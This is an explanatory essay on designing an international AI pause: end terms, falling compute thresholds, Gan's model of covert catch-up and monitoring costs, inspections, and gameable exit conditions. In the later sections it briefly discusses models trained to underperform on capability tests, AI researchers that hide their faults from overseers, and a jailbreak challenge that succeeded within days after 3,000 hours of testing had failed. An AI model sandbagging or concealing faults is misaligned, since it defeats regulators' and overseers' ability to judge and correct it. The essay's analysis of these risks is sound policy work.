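| | Finke | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above a compute cap | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Progress beyond top human experts |
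| End term | Five years, then agreed conditions | Conditions only | Restart planned for 2040 |
| If the parties deadlock | Presumably lapses | Continues | Unclear |

A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that Plan A describes in detail how governments would make compute visible to each other but contains no decision procedures. Washington and Beijing could reach 2040 disagreeing about whether alignment was solved, with no agreed way to settle it. Kokotajlo expects hundreds of officials on each side to be in constant contact, as American and Soviet staffs were during the Second World War. That would help with everyday problems, but the plan would still need a rule about who decides.

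### Why a date is easy to verify and inaccurate

Finke judges end terms by accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, in that order of importance. An accurate term tracks whether the danger has passed, even when people try to manipulate it. The sovereignty criterion is how much sovereignty the term leaves to each state. A verifiable term leaves no doubt about whether it has been met, and a term has precedent if earlier treaties have used it successfully.

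| End term | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No end term | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

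A fixed date is easy to verify but scores low on accuracy, because five years could pass without anyone learning to control AI. Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to absorb the effects of AI, is the only condition for ending the pause that scores high on accuracy, but the parties would have to agree on how much progress is enough.

Finke's design combines a date with conditions for relaxing the limits. The date makes the agreement simple to sign, and the new organisation uses the time to work out accurate conditions. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was similar in that governments first committed to research, then agreed on binding limits two years later. Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

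The withdrawal clause is for a different emergency, in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest anyone has completed a frontier data centre is about four months, so Finke sets the notice period at four months to let signatories leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice because they worry about the country that leaves. During that year, it must hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Few governments would openly leave on those terms, so a determined one might cheat instead.

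### Falling compute thresholds

Compute is easy to count, but a given amount of it yields more capability each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a monitoring threshold would have to fall by the same factor each year to keep covering equally capable models, or by a factor of 243 (3⁵) over five years.

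If the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls 243-fold in five years, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train at the start would then take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²². The draft also lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. If each performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need four years to reach 10²⁴. After the 243-fold fall, they could train an equally capable model in six days.

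Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the number of operations needed 7.2-fold. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research on algorithms, although they say such a ban is normally a bad idea. If the ban worked perfectly, the threshold would not have to change. Finke's proposal allows this research and accepts that models will keep improving under the cap, which makes it closer to a slowdown than a pause. With less compute for experiments, algorithms might improve more slowly than threefold a year, but nobody knows how much more slowly.

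### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

Chips keep accumulating even when research stops. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this affects a pause between a leading country and one six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by picking up the leader's methods, which closes a share *δ* of the capability gap *G* each month. If the leader halts and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up in

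*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

Copying slows as the gap closes because less is left to copy, so the follower needs more time to catch up than the length of the original lead. In Gan's main example, copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, and the follower takes 12 months to close the six-month gap. The example also assumes that the follower's own research speeds up over time.

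If both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes, the leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme, which the example sets at zero. The capability gap is the same as on the first day of the pause, but the follower has more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the later a secret programme starts, the faster it runs.

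Whether the follower cheats depends on the payoffs, which are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other side restarts and both get 1. With a probability *q* of being caught in time, cheating has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which falls below the 2.5 from pausing once *q* exceeds about 32 percent.

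Monitoring that would average *m* findings a month catches a cheat within *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that probability to reach 32 percent, *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. Each country pays 27*m* for the monitoring and gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will pay for at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. With a shorter window, monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

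| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race. Gan finds that cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes 6.89 months.

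| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

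Matched safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. With cheaper monitoring, cooperation does not actually fail at month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, because a side that started cheating after that point could not catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. A known end date is therefore reassuring here, whereas in the last-round problem it encourages cheating.

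These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. With the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's own worked example, cooperation can be sustained only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also counts being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the same example the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Deterrence is also a low standard, because when monitoring is just good enough to make cheating unprofitable, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time.

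The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. As long as compute grows while capabilities stand still, a secret programme gets faster, and the visible gap between the two countries does not reveal this speedup.

### Would Plan A's five years hold?

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Gan also tried a 72-month pause in a world where AI advances more slowly. In that case, cooperation could be sustained until month 19.1, or month 27.8 with matched safety research, both less than half of Plan A's term.

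Extending Gan's equations to the end of five years gives a catch-up time of about one month. For cooperation to last all five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. But the result depends heavily on how fast compute grows. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold between 2033 and 2040, or one doubling a year, which is half the rate Gan assumes. By a rough calculation with the same equations, cooperation would then last about three years at Gan's monitoring cost and the full five at half that cost. A treaty could set the growth rate directly, which is probably easier than cutting monitoring costs to a sixth.

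Other features of Plan A shorten the window. It lets other countries catch up to the frontier to avoid a monopoly on AI, and in Gan's model near equals have less time to respond. It also pauses at a much higher level of capability than Gan's example, so a secret programme would have better AI researchers to work with. However, Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, which could make monitoring cheaper.

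The growth in compute would also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. This is the overhang objection from 2023, but on a far larger scale. Forethought, a research organisation, uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. By that estimate, a transition that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

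*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, which defends the plan, ranks a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than a covert project. Kokotajlo proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. But a government planning a breakout would guard its data centres, and the other governments would have to destroy their own just when they felt most threatened. Scher and colleagues mention a more reliable method, a remote switch that lets each side permanently shut off the other's chips. It would work without the other side's consent, though a government might also use it in an unrelated dispute. A simpler remedy is to limit the growth of compute from the start, which *Additional research for Plan A* describes as easier to enforce than the published version of the plan.

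### What inspectors would check

Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres are used only as their owners claim, and that no undeclared ones exist. This is easier because AI chips are expensive, specialised and made by few manufacturers. Scher and colleagues would track new chips from the factory and trace old ones through sales records, power use and intelligence gathering. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s would move to a monitored site, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new one.

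Proving that nothing is hidden is much harder. A country can open every declared data centre and still be unable to show that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges, along with the conflict between transparency and security. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute by the start of a deal, with a median equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At the speed assumed above, that many chips could complete the largest training run allowed by Scher and colleagues in about 22 minutes.

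Kokotajlo replies that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is a good answer while the open projects are still advancing. After 2035 they would no longer be advancing, and even a slow covert project would gain on them.

Research is the hardest activity to monitor because it may leave little physical trace. Scher and colleagues propose having inspectors interview scientists and track where they work, placing auditors in high-risk organisations, and offering whistleblowers asylum. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers and that the number critical to frontier models is probably in the hundreds, so monitoring them is feasible. But they concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could develop a different approach to AI unnoticed.

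The draft's inspection rules also have an avoidable weakness. A country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, the same annual limit that the United States proposed for nuclear inspections in 1961. However, the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services. Letting inspections go ahead unless the council voted to stop them would remove that veto.

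### Conditions that never come to hold

Conditions for lifting a pause may turn it into a permanent ban. For example, a consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence may never form. Finke warns that requiring a global AI project could have the same effect, since few governments would want to create a body that powerful. If the condition also required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the agreement in force by staying out.

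Scher and colleagues accept the possibility of a very long halt. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders can shorten a long halt later, though under their draft both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to do so. They also admit that leaders may eventually have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement.

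Plan A tries to make its condition achievable by pausing later. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks that a vast number of trustworthy AIs doing research at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate research at all. They argue that the first AIs able to do so may not be aligned or controllable, in which case their help with alignment couldn't be trusted.

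The right condition for ending a pause depends on the level of AI capability at which it begins. If AI systems that can do research as well as top human experts are trustworthy, a pause at that level has a realistic way to end. If they aren't, the parties could spend five years collecting safety research from systems that hide their faults, and formally meet the condition without having made AI safe. Nobody has yet shown which is the case, and that uncertainty favours starting the pause earlier, although it would then last much longer.

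### Conditions that people can game

Companies with billions at stake would work to satisfy the wording of a condition for ending a pause, whether or not that served its purpose. In one example that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get an AI system to give harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the system faced an open challenge, several people managed it within five days. If the condition for lifting a pause had been 3,000 hours of unsuccessful attacks, the parties would have lifted it too soon.

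Opponents of AI could cheat as well. If the pause ended only after a period without serious AI incidents, they could cause an incident to prolong it. Finke adds that an absence of incidents under the restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a similar problem in domestic rules. Companies might train their models to do badly on capability tests so that regulators would let them continue. The project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and searching company records for signs of deliberate underperformance. It is less confident in outside experts who estimate a company's overall risk, because the company would press them for a low number.

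Finke's main safeguard is that the new organisation's proposed conditions take effect only if the parties accept them, so a government that suspects a loophole can refuse. Raising the cap in steps helps too, because governments can study the models trained under each new limit before allowing larger ones. But this doesn't help if the first step is large enough to produce a model that people can't control.
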